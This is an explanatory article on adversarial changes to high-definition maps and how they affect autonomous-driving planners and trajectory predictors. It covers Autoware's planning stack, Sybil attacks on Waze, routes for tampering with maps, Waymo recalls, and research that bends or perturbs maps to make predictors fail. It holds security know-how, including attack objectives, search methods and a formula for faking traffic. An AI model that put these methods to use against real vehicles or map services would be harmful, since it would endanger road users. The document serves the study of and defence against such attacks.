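# Adversarial changes to high-definition map data and their effects on autonomous driving planners

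## How an autonomous vehicle plans with a high-definition map

A high-definition (HD) map is a stored, machine-readable road map that gives the positions of lane boundaries, stop lines and traffic lights to within centimeters or decimeters, along with the connections between lanes and the traffic rules on each. In many autonomous vehicles, the planner, the software that works out the vehicle's path and speeds, takes the shape of the lane ahead from this map. It uses the sensors mainly for what the map cannot hold, such as other cars, pedestrians and the color of a traffic light. If someone alters the map, the planner may produce a smooth path out of the lane, a path that the vehicle cannot drive, or a stop in the middle of the road. Sato, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) note in *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper on tampered maps, that researchers have studied this danger far less than attacks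 on cameras and lidar, the laser scanners that many of these vehicles use to measure distance.

The idea of the HD map dates to a 2010 Mercedes-Benz research workshop in Stuttgart, according to *High-Definition Maps* (2023), a survey by Elghazaly, Frank and colleagues. Digital road maps were accurate to 5 to 10 meters in the 1990s, and maps used for driver assistance in the 2000s were accurate to about 50 centimeters. Neither is accurate enough to keep a car in its lane without a driver. The survey gives a figure below 10 centimeters for HD maps. In *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024), Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues write that the industry usually requires 10 to 20 centimeters, but they know of no official document that sets a requirement.

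### The layers of the map

There is no common standard for the contents either. Elghazaly and colleagues sort them into six layers, and Sato and colleagues add typical update intervals from the Automotive Edge Computing Consortium, an industry group.

| Layer | What it holds | Typical update |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A 3D model of the surroundings, usually a cloud of lidar points | Weeks to months |
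| Geometric | Lane borders, centerlines, curbs and crossings as points, lines and polygons | Days to weeks |
| Semantic | What those shapes mean: lane type, direction, speed limit, traffic signs | Days to weeks |
| Road connectivity | Which lane leads into which | Days to weeks |
| Priors | Patterns from past drives, such as traffic flow or parking occupancy | Every few hours |
| Real-time | Congestion, closures, weather | Continuous |

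Commercial maps organize this information differently (HERE and TomTom each use three layers), and some hold less of it. Autoware, an open-source driving system that researchers often use for tests, uses a point cloud map, which corresponds to the base layer, and a "vector map", which contains the lanes, their rules and their connections. The planner works from the vector map, so most of what follows concerns that file.

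### One lanelet as data

Autoware's vector map uses the Lanelet2 format, whose basic unit is a short piece of lane called a lanelet. *Lanelet Primitives*, a page of the Lanelet2 documentation, defines a lanelet as a section along which the traffic rules stay the same. Each lanelet has exactly one left and one right boundary, and each boundary is an ordered list of points joined by straight lines.

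On disk this is very plain. TIER IV's *lanelet2 format extension*, from the Japanese company that makes a map editor for Autoware, shows a point as an ID number with a latitude, a longitude and an elevation. A sample lanelet in TIER IV's documentation takes seven lines of text: it refers to line 34406 as its left boundary and line 34407 as its right one, and adds a speed limit and two labels. Here is a lanelet about 3 meters wide that bends gently to the left, with invented coordinates in meters (distance forward, distance to the left):

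| Point | Left boundary | Right boundary | Centerline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 3.0) | (0, 0.0) | (0, 1.5) |
| 2 | (10, 3.0) | (10, 0.0) | (10, 1.5) |
| 3 | (20, 3.5) | (20, 0.5) | (20, 2.0) |
| 4 | (30, 5.0) | (30, 2.0) | (30, 3.5) |

The file can omit the last column, the centerline. If it does, the Lanelet2 software calculates one from the boundaries. Autoware's *Lane*, a guideline for map makers, states that the vehicle by default drives along the midpoints between the left and right boundaries. The boundaries therefore both mark the edges of the lane and determine the line the vehicle follows. Moving the left boundary at point 3 outward by 1 meter, to (20, 4.5), shifts the centerline there by half a meter, to (20, 2.5), without any edit to the centerline itself.

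A map maker can also store a centerline explicitly, for instance to keep the vehicle to one side of a wide lane. Autoware then uses the stored line for the vehicle's own path but still uses the midpoints for other purposes, such as predicting where other vehicles will go. The same guideline includes a drawing of a bad centerline that jumps sideways in sharp steps, with a note that the vehicle cannot follow it.

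Points also determine how lanelets connect. One lanelet leads into the next when its two boundaries end at the points where the next one's boundaries start. An edit that breaks this match can disconnect the lane from the road network, even if the gap is too small to see.

### A turn at an intersection

A vehicle in Japan, where traffic keeps left, must cross the oncoming lane to turn right at an intersection with traffic lights. Planning software usually splits this task into three levels, and Autoware's documentation is detailed enough to follow the turn through each.

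Planning starts with the mission planner, which searches the lane network for a route from the vehicle's position to its destination. It outputs the route as a sequence of lane IDs, for example those of an approach lane, a turning lane and an exit lane. At this level Autoware does not consider other road users or roadworks, and it keeps the route until it receives a new destination or new checkpoints. The route message contains no lane shapes, so a bent boundary would normally have no effect at this level. A false connection or a reversed lane direction, however, could send the vehicle down a different road.

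The behavior planner is the first level to use lane shape. Autoware's *Planning component design* describes how it builds a reference path from the centerlines of the chosen lanes and marks the drivable area on both sides. Separate modules then apply the traffic rules, and nearly all of them combine a map entry with something the sensors detect. For the traffic light, a module combines the stop line from the map with the color from the camera. For the right turn, a module combines the map's turning-lane label and lane priorities with the oncoming cars that the sensors detect. Similar modules handle crosswalks and bicycles that come up from behind in the blind spot. The behavior planner's output is still rough. Autoware's interface description, *Planning*, calls it a sequence of approximate positions with maximum speeds, and the points are usually about a meter apart.

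The motion planner turns the path into a trajectory the vehicle can execute, usually ten seconds long with a point every tenth of a second. It smooths the path, fits it to the way the vehicle steers, keeps it inside the drivable area, and sets speeds that allow for obstacles and the sharpness of the curve. A few modules at this level read the map directly, for example to find guard rails, but most map information reaches the motion planner through the path and the drivable area. Smoothing can remove a small kink in a centerline, but it cannot detect that the whole lane is in the wrong place, because its limits come from the same lane boundaries.

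A feasible trajectory is a planned path, with speeds, that the vehicle can follow within its limits of steering, grip and acceleration. Feasibility depends on speed as well as shape, because a bend that is harmless at 10 km/h may need more grip than the tires have at 50 km/h. A planner fails when it returns no usable trajectory, returns an infeasible one, or halts the vehicle short of its goal.

Autoware tests for some of this before the trajectory goes to the steering and brakes. Its *Trajectory Checker* flags turns too sharp for the vehicle, headings that change too quickly from point to point, and excessive sideways acceleration. Autoware's *Planning Validator* lists three settings for what happens next: send the faulty trajectory anyway, send nothing, or send the last valid one again. None of the three tests checks whether the lane is where the map puts it, so a gentle curve into the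 oncoming lane can pass them all. By the definition above, such a curve is not a planner failure, because the planner worked correctly on false data, though it may well be a worse outcome for the people in the car.

### How the vehicle finds its place on the map

To use a centerline, a vehicle needs an accurate estimate of its position relative to it. Satellite positioning alone is accurate to about 10 meters, roughly the width of three lanes, according to Autoware's *Localization component design*. Elghazaly and colleagues say autonomous driving requires accuracy of 10 centimeters. Correction signals can improve satellite positioning to about that level under an open sky, but tunnels and tall buildings block satellite signals.

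An autonomous vehicle usually locates itself by matching sensor data against the map. In the default setup described in Autoware's *Localization*, software aligns the current lidar scan with the stored point cloud, then combines the result with data from motion sensors and wheel speed. The error is about 10 centimeters. The method becomes unstable where there is little structure to match, as in tunnels or open country, and where the surroundings have changed since they were mapped, for example because of snow or a demolished building.

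The lidar matching in this setup uses the point cloud, and the planner uses the vector map. Moving a lane boundary in the vector map does not change the point cloud, so the position estimate stays accurate and the vehicle follows the false lane with ten-centimeter precision. Sato and colleagues list localization among the functions that altered lanes would disturb. That is plausible for vehicles that locate themselves by comparing painted lane lines with the map, another common method, but it should not happen with Autoware's default.

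### Why a map error is different from a camera error

If a camera-based detector misreads a lane line in one frame, the software can average the mistake away using the next frames, which arrive a fraction of a second apart and usually show the line from slightly different angles. An error in the map, however, is present on every pass until someone corrects the file, which may take days or weeks for lane geometry, given the intervals above.

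Fleets commonly fetch their maps from central servers, so one false entry at the source can affect every vehicle that relies on it. Sato and colleagues call this a systemic risk. He, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification*, point out that a map defect can also spread within a single vehicle, because localization, perception, prediction and planning all use the map as a common model of the road. Since the same defect can mislead several of these functions, agreement between two of them is weak evidence that either is right.

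This contrast has limits, because false paint on the asphalt also stays put and can mislead every camera that passes, though only at that spot. Live sensors may also compensate for part of a map error, as Sato and colleagues acknowledge about their own simulation. They expect sensors to help least in snow, on roads with faded markings, and at intersections where the paint has gaps. Another case, described by He and colleagues, is a sharp curve just beyond the top of a hill, which the forward cameras cannot yet see. A stored map is most valuable in these places, so an error in it can also do the most harm there.

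### Three ways for a map to be wrong

Some maps contain errors from the time they are made. Survey vehicles collect the raw data, and people and software turn it into lanes. Wijaya and colleagues describe this long process as prone to errors. Instead of using survey vehicles, He and colleagues generate maps from public road data. They group the typical inconsistencies as geometric, topological (lanes that connect wrongly or not at all) and elevation-related. Autoware's guideline for map makers illustrates several smaller errors, such as a boundary that strays from the painted line or a lanelet with a kink at its end.

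Other maps were accurate when they were made but are now out of date. Crews repaint lanes, move crossings and open building sites. Wijaya and colleagues stress that small changes like these happen every day in unpredictable places, and that survey vehicles are too expensive to have everywhere. Ordinary navigation maps also go out of date. Sato and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which a family alleges that a maps app led a driver off a collapsed bridge to his death.

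Sato and colleagues define map tampering as deliberate modification of an HD map to mislead autonomous vehicles. The false data might enter through a compromised supplier, the update process or an openly editable source map. Researchers imitate tampering by changing maps in simulation. "Map perturbation" is the general term for any such change, hostile or experimental.

A planner cannot distinguish production mistakes, outdated data, and tampering from the coordinates alone, and a half-meter shift has the same effect whatever its cause. But these causes tend to produce different kinds of error. Production mistakes occur at arbitrary locations and often make the map internally inconsistent. An outdated map is usually consistent because it describes a road that existed. Someone tampering with the map can choose the location and size of the change, and can keep the lanes connected and the curves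 smooth. Accidental errors are therefore a poor guide to how bad a deliberate one could be.

### Stored maps and maps built while driving

How much a change to the map matters depends on how heavily the vehicle relies on its stored map. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the standard example of heavy reliance. Sato and colleagues say that it must map a new area in detail before operating there. Vimal (2026) reported in August, in *Waymo to enter EU market with Munich robotaxi plans*, that the company would first send manually driven cars through Munich to build HD maps of the streets. Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, also relies heavily on stored maps, as does Autoware.

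Tesla is the usual counterexample. Sato and colleagues write that its cars work primarily from live perception and use basic map data for certain navigation functions. They caution against applying their results to systems of that type.

Online map construction lies between the two. In this approach, a neural network draws a local lane map from the vehicle's own sensors during the drive. Wijaya and colleagues trace the trend to a 2022 paper. The survey *Maps for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes driving maps as developing from HD maps to less detailed "lite" maps and then to "implicit" maps, which exist only as values inside a neural network. He and colleagues note that the learned methods need large amounts of labeled training data, may do worse on roads unlike those in the training set, and have intermediate steps that are hard to inspect. When the vehicle draws its own map, an attacker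 has no stored map file to target but can still try to falsify what the sensors pick up.

A vehicle that uses a learned planner can still depend on a stored map. Autoware now offers a learned planner as an alternative to its rule-based one, but its mission planner picks lanes from the stored map with either option.

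## How false data could enter a map: warnings from 2015 to 2024

Early evidence that outsiders can falsify a live map comes from navigation apps, which learn about traffic from their users' phones. Waze, which had about 50 million users when Google bought it in 2013, estimates the speed on each road from the phones' positions and lets drivers report accidents, closures and police. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested Waze with software that imitated phones and reported whatever positions the team chose. Security researchers call these imitation phones Sybil devices, where "Sybil" refers to many false identities controlled by one person.

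### False traffic on Waze and Google Maps

A single simulated phone could place any kind of event anywhere on Waze's map. Wang and colleagues confirmed this with three tests at each of more than 50 locations. A false event stayed up for about 30 minutes unless two users in a row marked it as "not there". The team worked on empty roads in the small hours and stopped whenever a real Waze user came near, so the tests don't show how real drivers would have reacted.

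False congestion was just as easy on an empty road, where one slow imitation car was enough. Waze marked a highway with a 65 mph limit as congested once the car dropped below about 40 mph. Tests on 18 more roads in five US states and British Columbia gave the same result. On a busier road, the imitation cars have to outvote real ones driving at normal speed. By varying the numbers of slow and fast cars, the team worked out a formula that matched the speed Waze displayed:

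displayed speed = (v_major × n_major + v_avg × n_minor) / (n_major + n_minor)

Here n_major and n_minor are the sizes of the larger and smaller groups of cars, v_major is the speed of the larger group, and v_avg is the plain average speed of all the cars. With three cars at 10 mph and one at 30 mph, the average is 15 mph, but the formula gives (10 × 3 + 15 × 1) / 4 = 11.25 mph. The extra weight for the majority protects the map from one odd phone, but it also gives more influence to anyone who can supply most of the phones.

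Waze rerouted the driver as soon as a detour looked faster than the supposedly jammed road. Fake accidents and roadworks entered on Waze also appeared on Google Maps about two minutes later, but fake congestion did not.

Wang and colleagues proposed a defense based on the fact that an imitation phone can never be physically close to a real one. The server would occasionally have one phone broadcast a random code over WiFi and a nearby phone send it back. In highway tests at about 65 mph, the second phone received the code 98% of the time within 80 meters and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 meters. Each exchange links the two phones, and over time these links form a network in which the imitations cluster together, with few links to real phones. An algorithm scores each phone by how easily short random walks reach it from a few trusted points, such as the WiFi of known hotels.

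In a simulated network of 10,000 real users and 1,000 imitations, the algorithm ranked a random imitation below a random real user more than 98% of the time when the attacker used only one physical phone to make links. The attacker needed at least 500 physical phones on the road to make the ranking no better than chance. Wang and colleagues caution that real Waze data could give different figures. The check establishes only that a phone exists, so a real phone can still send a false report. After the team informed Google, Waze reduced the location data its app sent, which made users harder to track. The team still considered fake devices an unsolved problem in 2016.

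Real phones can also feed false traffic data to a map. On February 1, 2020, Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 second-hand smartphones through Berlin, and Google Maps changed the empty road from green to red. Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020), in *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps*, begin with this stunt and add the reverse case, in which phones report normal speeds on a jammed road and the app sends more cars into the jam.

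Raponi and colleagues propose six countermeasures. Phones could check their satellite position against the mobile network, but this is useless if the phone's owner is the attacker. The other five are for the map service, which could compare positions with the phone's other sensors, look for sudden jams or mass jumps in position, tie each account to one physical phone, give each phone a trust score, or consult a city's own traffic sensors. The researchers acknowledge that all of these have weaknesses. For example, an attacker can also falsify the other sensor readings, and a large group of phones can raise one another's trust scores. The paper is a catalog of threats and ideas and includes no tests of how well the countermeasures work.

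### What false traffic reports can and cannot change

These attacks change routes and travel times by diverting cars around jams that don't exist or sending them into real ones. In an HD map, such traffic data would belong to the real-time layer and perhaps the priors. None of the false reports contained a lane boundary or a centerline. Waze lets users edit roads, but Wang and colleagues tested only events and congestion. An autonomous vehicle misled in this way would probably take a slower street but still keep properly to its lane, so the attacks provide little evidence about whether false data can make a planner fail.

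The way the data reaches the server does carry over to HD maps. A map service collects reports from many devices, cannot reliably confirm where each device is, and publishes what most of the reports show. If the reports described lanes instead of traffic, the same weakness would affect lane geometry.

### The concern moves to HD maps

Sato and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by Luo and colleagues with identifying HD maps as a possible target. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of attacks and defenses, describes two ways to corrupt a map that vehicles update over the network. An attacker could create many fake drivers at one location, as in the Waze study, or intercept a vehicle's message to the map server and alter it, so that the server passes the false version on to other vehicles.

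Deng and colleagues judged such attacks harmful, because many vehicles share one service, but difficult, because encryption can hinder them. They set the subject aside as a matter for cybersecurity and devoted most of the survey to sensors and neural networks. Although they considered HD maps, their account stayed close to its origins in navigation apps. The false information they described was still mainly about traffic, and they did not discuss altered lanes.

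The 2024 overview by Wijaya and colleagues suggests that false data could change the lanes in a map. Instead of waiting for survey vehicles, a map company can let ordinary cars report what their cameras and lidar detect, and many of the methods in the overview use these reports to add, delete or move lane markings. Wijaya and colleagues warn that someone could use a fleet of vehicles to send false data about one area and trigger a false update. They present this as an open challenge, in a single paragraph and without an experiment.

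The usual safeguard is agreement among vehicles. *Operational Behavior of a High Definition Map Application* (2020), an Automotive Edge Computing Consortium white paper on data traffic, describes one design that requires dozens of vehicles to detect a change before the change enters the map. This works well against faulty sensors, which tend to fail in different ways, but much less well against vehicles that deliberately send the same false data. Wijaya and colleagues also mention CrowdRep, a system that rates contributors by reputation, though colluding vehicles might inflate their ratings just as colluding phones could.

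A map service also can't simply refuse doubtful changes. The Automotive Edge Computing Consortium estimates from Japanese data that an average car passes roadworks 2.3 times a day, so true reports of changed roads arrive constantly. Neither the white paper nor the overview gives the number of vehicles an attacker would need to get a false lane accepted.

### Three routes into a stored map

In 2025 Sato and colleagues grouped the ways false data could enter a map into three types. They assume the attacker understands the map format and knows which roads the target vehicles are likely to use. The attacker needs no access to any vehicle's onboard electronics.

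- **The supply chain.** Government agencies, mapping companies and the operators of cloud servers may all handle a map before it reaches a car. If an attacker compromises one of them, the false data arrives from a source that everyone downstream trusts.
- **The update mechanism.** Here the attacker leaves the organizations alone and feeds false observations into the process that merges data from many vehicles. This is the route that Wijaya and colleagues warn about. The false observations could also come from honest vehicles that pass misleading paint on the road.
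- **Openly editable maps.** Anyone can edit OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world that volunteers maintain, and some HD maps draw on it. Sato and colleagues note that Uber has edited OpenStreetMap to improve its own routing, and they expect more companies to rely on such sources.

Each route faces different safeguards. False observations are checked against other vehicles' data, but a compromised supplier may bypass that check. Other volunteers can see an edit to a public map and may revert it before anyone builds an HD map from it. There is little evidence for any of the three routes. Sato and colleagues reason from how maps are made, and in their own experiment they widened one lane in simulation by editing the map file directly. For misleading paint, they cite a demonstration against a car's lane detection and suggest that similar tricks could corrupt a map.

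### How long a false entry lasts

A false event on Waze disappeared after half an hour. Lane geometry in an HD map is updated every few days to weeks, so a false lane boundary can remain for two weeks, almost 700 times as long.

The update intervals that Sato and colleagues give for the map's layers are rougher than they look. They attribute the figures to the consortium's white paper, but the white paper has four layers instead of six, and it sorts them by how often the information itself changes:

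| Layer | Examples | Time between changes |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent static | Lanes, traffic signals, 3D road structure | A day or longer |
| Transient static | Roadworks, lane closures, accidents | Less than several hours |
| Transient dynamic | Fallen objects, illegally parked cars, sudden heavy rain | Less than several minutes |
| Highly dynamic | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians | Less than several seconds |

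A car does not necessarily receive a new map each time the road changes. The white paper assumes that providers send static maps to cars "a few times or more per month", which fits the days to weeks that Sato and colleagues give for lanes.

Even regular updates do not guarantee that a false lane will be corrected. If an update contains only the parts of the map that someone has rechecked, a false lane elsewhere remains, possibly for much longer than the update interval. Many cars may soon detect the mismatch between the map and the road if the road is busy, but it may go undetected for a long time on a quiet one.

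### Real incidents

None of the works discussed here documents anyone deliberately altering the HD map of a deployed fleet. The only real incident Sato and colleagues cite, the collapsed bridge, involved an ordinary navigation map.

Honest gaps in an HD map have contributed to at least one recall. On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car pulling over in an alley in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole, at 8 mph according to The Robot Report. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles and explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a form that manufacturers file with the US road safety regulator. Such a collision required four conditions at once:

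- The pole stood within the road boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

The filing lists both the driving software and the map as recalled components, and Waymo updated both. It added the missing road edges near poles, and every affected vehicle had the new map by June 6, 16 days after the collision. The case shows that a single map omission can matter even in a fleet with good sensors, but the omission alone did not cause the collision. If the software had rated the pole as dangerous, the car should have avoided it even with the faulty map.

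A map update has also been part of the remedy for a fault outside the map. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane and slowed down but did not stop. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and updated the vehicles' maps while it worked on a full fix.

Other recalls in 2026 involved roads that had temporarily changed. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June after some had driven past ramp closures and into freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo blames the defect on wrong priorities between hazards and a failure to recognize the construction zone, not on the map. Sinkewicz's *Waymo issues double safety recall days after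 California bans robotaxis from freeways* (2026) reports two more recalls in November, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control. It is unclear whether map data played any part in those two.

The lack of a known tampering case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The gap in Phoenix became public because a car hit a pole. When a company quietly corrects an error, it may never learn whether the cause was a mistake or tampering, because it cannot tell from the coordinates.

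## Altered maps in tests of trajectory prediction, 2021 to 2023

The fake phones on Waze changed traffic data but left lane positions unchanged. The first systematic tests that moved lanes come from research on trajectory prediction, which forecasts where other road users, or the vehicle itself, will go in the next few seconds. A 2021 study bends the whole road ahead of the car, often by several meters, while keeping it drivable. A 2023 study makes changes that are not easily noticed, such as shifting single map points by about a meter, and chooses the ones that harm the forecast most.

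A predictor is usually a neural network that takes a car's recent positions, the positions of the vehicles around it, and the lanes from the map. It predicts a handful of possible paths for the car, often with a probability for each. The planner uses these forecasts to judge, for example, whether an oncoming car will turn across the autonomous vehicle's path. A bad forecast can therefore lead to a bad maneuver, but the studies in this section measured only the forecasts.

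### Bending the road ahead

On the standard test data of the time, the best predictors almost never forecast a path off the road. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, tested whether this also held on roads of other shapes. They took recorded scenes from Argoverse, a public dataset that covers 290 kilometers of lanes in Pittsburgh and Miami, and bent the road in front of the car. The predictor receives two seconds of driving data and forecasts the next three seconds.

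The method starts by shifting and rotating each scene so that the car drives along the x-axis. Every map point (s_x, s_y) then moves sideways by an amount that depends only on how far ahead it lies:

new position = (s_x, s_y + f(s_x − b))

The function f is zero for negative inputs, so nothing changes closer than the border b, which the team set to 5 meters. Other vehicles on the bent stretch are shifted along with the road. The car's own past positions lie behind the border, so they do not reflect the bend.

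f has three versions. In the table, x is the distance beyond the border, and the examples apply the paper's sample settings to a road that was originally straight.

| Function | Sideways shift f(x) for x ≥ 0 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth turn | α₂ · x^α₃ up to x = α₁, then straight on in the direction reached | With α = (10, 0.002, 3), the road is 2 m to the side after 10 m and then runs at about 31° to its old direction |
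| Double turn | smooth(x) − smooth(x − β₂) | With the same turn and β₂ = 10, the road ends up parallel to its old line, 6 m to the side |
| Ripple road | γ₁ · (1 − cos(2πγ₂x)) | With γ = (6, 0.017), the road swings 12 m to the side and back every 59 m |

A sharp bend is a fair test only if a car could get around it. Bahari and colleagues therefore calculate the highest speed at which the tires still hold:

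v_max = √(μ g R)

Here R is the radius of the new road's tightest curve, g is gravitational acceleration, and μ is the coefficient of friction between tire and road, which they set to 0.7. If the recorded car was driving faster than v_max, they slow down its past track to match. The smooth turn in the table tightens to a radius of about 13 meters, which allows a maximum speed of about 34 km/h.

For each scene, a search then tries 60 combinations of function and settings and keeps the one that puts the largest share of the predicted points off the road. The test is black-box because the search needs only the predictor's outputs. A search over a fixed grid of settings found more failures than three more sophisticated methods, and it took 4 hours of computing time, compared with 12 to 25 hours for the others.

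### How often the predictors left the road

The team tested four models, three of them neural networks. LaneGCN, which represents the lanes as a network of connected points, had been among the top entries in the 2020 Argoverse forecasting contest. WIMP and DATF were two other leading models with public code. The fourth model was rule-based and follows the center of the lane within the limits of a car's steering. The figures are the share of scenes in which at least one predicted point was off the road.

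| Predictor | Original roads | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple road | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1% | 40% | 60% | 62% | 66% |
| WIMP | 1% | 46% | 50% | 58% | 63% |
| DATF | 2% | 77% | 76% | 80% | 82% |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More than 90% of the predictors' few failures on the original roads came from errors in the dataset's own map of the drivable area.

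The last column shows worst-case results. A scene counts as a failure if any of the bends in the search pushed even one predicted point off the road, so 66% is not the chance that LaneGCN fails on a random curve. The failure rate also depends on how sharp the bends may be. LaneGCN failed in 8% of scenes with the weakest bends tested and in 35% with somewhat stronger ones. On average, 23% of LaneGCN's predicted points were off the road in the worst case. The totals include scenes in which failure is nearly impossible, such as those with a stationary car. Without them, the worst-case failure rates rise to 81% for LaneGCN, 82% for WIMP and 99% for DATF.

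The three networks are also hard to rank because the team scored them differently. For LaneGCN, the team scored the predicted path with the highest probability. WIMP and DATF don't output probabilities, so the team scored whichever of their predicted paths was closest to the correct one, which is an easier test.

The lane follower's 0% failure rate is meant to show that the bent roads are drivable. In scenes where the recorded car had been going too fast for the new bend, slowing the car reduced the lane follower's failure rate from 3% to 1%.

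Bends found to make one predictor fail often make another fail too. Of the scenes that made LaneGCN predict a path off the road, 61% did the same to WIMP and 82% to DATF. An attacker would therefore not need access to the exact model in the car.

### Why the networks went straight on

Bahari and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data and hypothesized that a network can score well on it while hardly using the map, because in most recorded scenes the car's past motion already indicates its future. A car in the middle of a curve is already turning, and a car on a straight road is not. On the altered roads the car has not yet begun to turn, so only the map shows the upcoming turn.

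In *Stay on Track*, Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues (2023) ran two strong predictors, LaneGCN and MultiPath++, on the same bends and measured how much probability each gave to paths that leave the road. On double turns this was 63.9% for LaneGCN and 67.1% for MultiPath++, up from 0.7% and 1.7% on the original roads. The networks did no better on these turns than a crude rule that ignores the map and assumes the car keeps a fixed acceleration, which scored 57.6%.

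Heavy reliance on past motion is part of the problem, but removing that motion so that the network had to use the map did not solve it. A version of LaneGCN trained without motion history put 68.6% of its probability on off-road paths in the double turns, slightly more than before, and was much less accurate on ordinary roads. Hiding the history in half of the training examples also made little difference.

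### Similar roads in real cities, and retraining

Bahari and colleagues also checked whether the altered scenes resembled real places, since a drivable bend can still be unlike any existing road. From OpenStreetMap, they took 20,000 random map squares, 200 meters on a side, from each of four places (New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico). LaneGCN's map-reading component converted each square into 128 numbers, and a search tool found the ten real squares closest to each altered scene. LaneGCN's predictions also left the road at some real locations in all four places, though it handled others correctly.

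These examples show that such roads exist, but they give little indication of how common they are, because the team reports no failure rate for the real roads. The matches are also only partial, and "similar" means similar in the features that LaneGCN extracts, because the team used a component of that model to make the comparison.

The team then retrained LaneGCN for ten more rounds on a mixture of original and altered scenes. The worst-case failure rate fell from 66% to 46%, and the share of off-road points fell from 23% to 14%. On the original scenes, the average error stayed at 1.35 meters and the error at the end of the forecast stayed at 2.98 meters. However, the retrained model still failed in almost half of the scenes, and the test used the same three kinds of bend as the training.

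### A true map ignored and a false map followed

The failure in these tests is close to the opposite of the one a tampered map could cause. The tests treat the bent road as the real road, and the predictor fails because it does not follow the map. When someone tampers with a map, the real road stays the same, and the danger is that the vehicle follows the altered map.

| | Predictor follows the map | Predictor continues the past motion |
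|---|---|---|
| The road really bends | Correct forecast | Off-road forecast, the failure in these tests |
| The bend exists only in the map | Wrong forecast, the danger in tampering | Correct forecast |

If someone adds a false bend to the map of a straight road, the human driver of the car in front still sees the real road and drives straight. LaneGCN, which mostly extends the car's past motion, would probably predict this correctly. The rule-based lane follower, which scored perfectly in the tests above, would wrongly forecast a turn.

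A low off-road rate on bent roads is therefore not evidence that a predictor is safe against map tampering. Such a predictor may even be more vulnerable, since retraining on bent roads rewards a network for relying on the map over the car's own motion. This is an inference, because none of the teams that made predictors follow bent roads better also tested them on an incorrect map. But *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) describes the same mechanism for maps that a neural network draws during the drive: most predictors treat the map as certain, so if the mapping network draws a sharp turn by mistake, the forecast will be "confident yet incorrect".

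### Small changes within a fixed bound

The second early study, *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks* (Zheng, Ying and colleagues, 2023), treated the altered map as false. It assumed an attacker who can edit maps on the server from which vehicles download them. The attacker wants to make forecasts as wrong as possible without visibly changing the map. The correct forecast is the path the car actually drove in the recording, so a predictor does badly if the altered map misleads it.

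In symbols, x is the map around a car, H the car's past track, F its actual future, δ the change to the map, and f the predictor. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

maximize ADE(F, f(H, x + δ)) + FDE(F, f(H, x + δ)), subject to C(x, x + δ) < ε

ADE, the average displacement error, is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over the forecast. FDE, the final displacement error, is the distance between them at the end of the forecast. C measures the size of the change, and ε is the bound on C.

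The bound on the attacker's changes depends on how the predictor stores its map. Two of the four models in the study, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, use an overhead image of 100 by 100 pixels, with separate layers for features such as the drivable area. For these models, the attacker may either change every pixel by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 or flip at most 50 pixels completely. The other two, PGP and LaPred, store lanes as rows of points. The attacker may change each x or y coordinate by at most 1.0, presumably a meter, so a point can move up to about 1.4 meters diagonally.

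In the white-box version, the attacker knows all the model's internals and can calculate how a tiny change in each coordinate would affect the error. The attacker then moves each coordinate by a tenth of the bound in whichever direction makes the forecast worse. The attacker repeats this 100 times, moving any coordinate that passes the bound back to it. When the attack flips pixels instead, the attacker flips the few with the most influence at each step.

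In the black-box version, the attacker can only run the model and look at its forecasts. Zheng and colleagues used particle swarm optimization, which repeatedly adjusts a set of candidate changes (100 for the point maps), moving each toward the best solutions found so far. Image maps have too many pixels to search this way, so the search places only two rectangles, at most 6 by 6, and varies their position, size and angle.

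The tests used 9,040 road users from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. For each road user, the models were given two seconds of past motion and made ten forecasts of the next six seconds, of which only the best counted toward the score. The white-box figures in the table are for slight changes to all pixels or points. All errors are in meters.

| Predictor | Map | Average error: original / white-box / black-box | Final error: original / white-box / black-box |
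|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | Image | 2.37 / 4.43 / 2.71 | 5.36 / 11.11 / 6.67 |
| AgentFormer | Image | 1.45 / 2.59 / 1.70 | 2.86 / 6.10 / 3.73 |
| PGP | Points | 0.94 / 1.61 / 1.26 | 1.55 / 3.58 / 2.92 |
| LaPred | Points | 1.22 / 1.73 / 1.41 | 2.24 / 3.91 / 2.93 |

The paper reports that the attacks increased prediction errors by 29 to 110%. Both figures are averages over the white-box and black-box attacks, with 29% for LaPred's average error and 110% for PGP's final error. Single results range from 14% (Trajectron++, average error, black-box) to 131% (PGP, final error, white-box). The white-box attacks still raised the errors when the team cut the bound to a quarter of its original value.

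These numbers are hard to apply to an attack on a real map server because the attacker in the experiment computes a separate altered map for each car at each moment, using an objective that includes both the car's past track and its actual future. Someone editing a file on a server would have to make one change in advance that works on every car, without knowing which cars will pass or where they will turn. Zheng and colleagues did not test one fixed change against many cars, so their figures are best read as an upper range for changes of this size.

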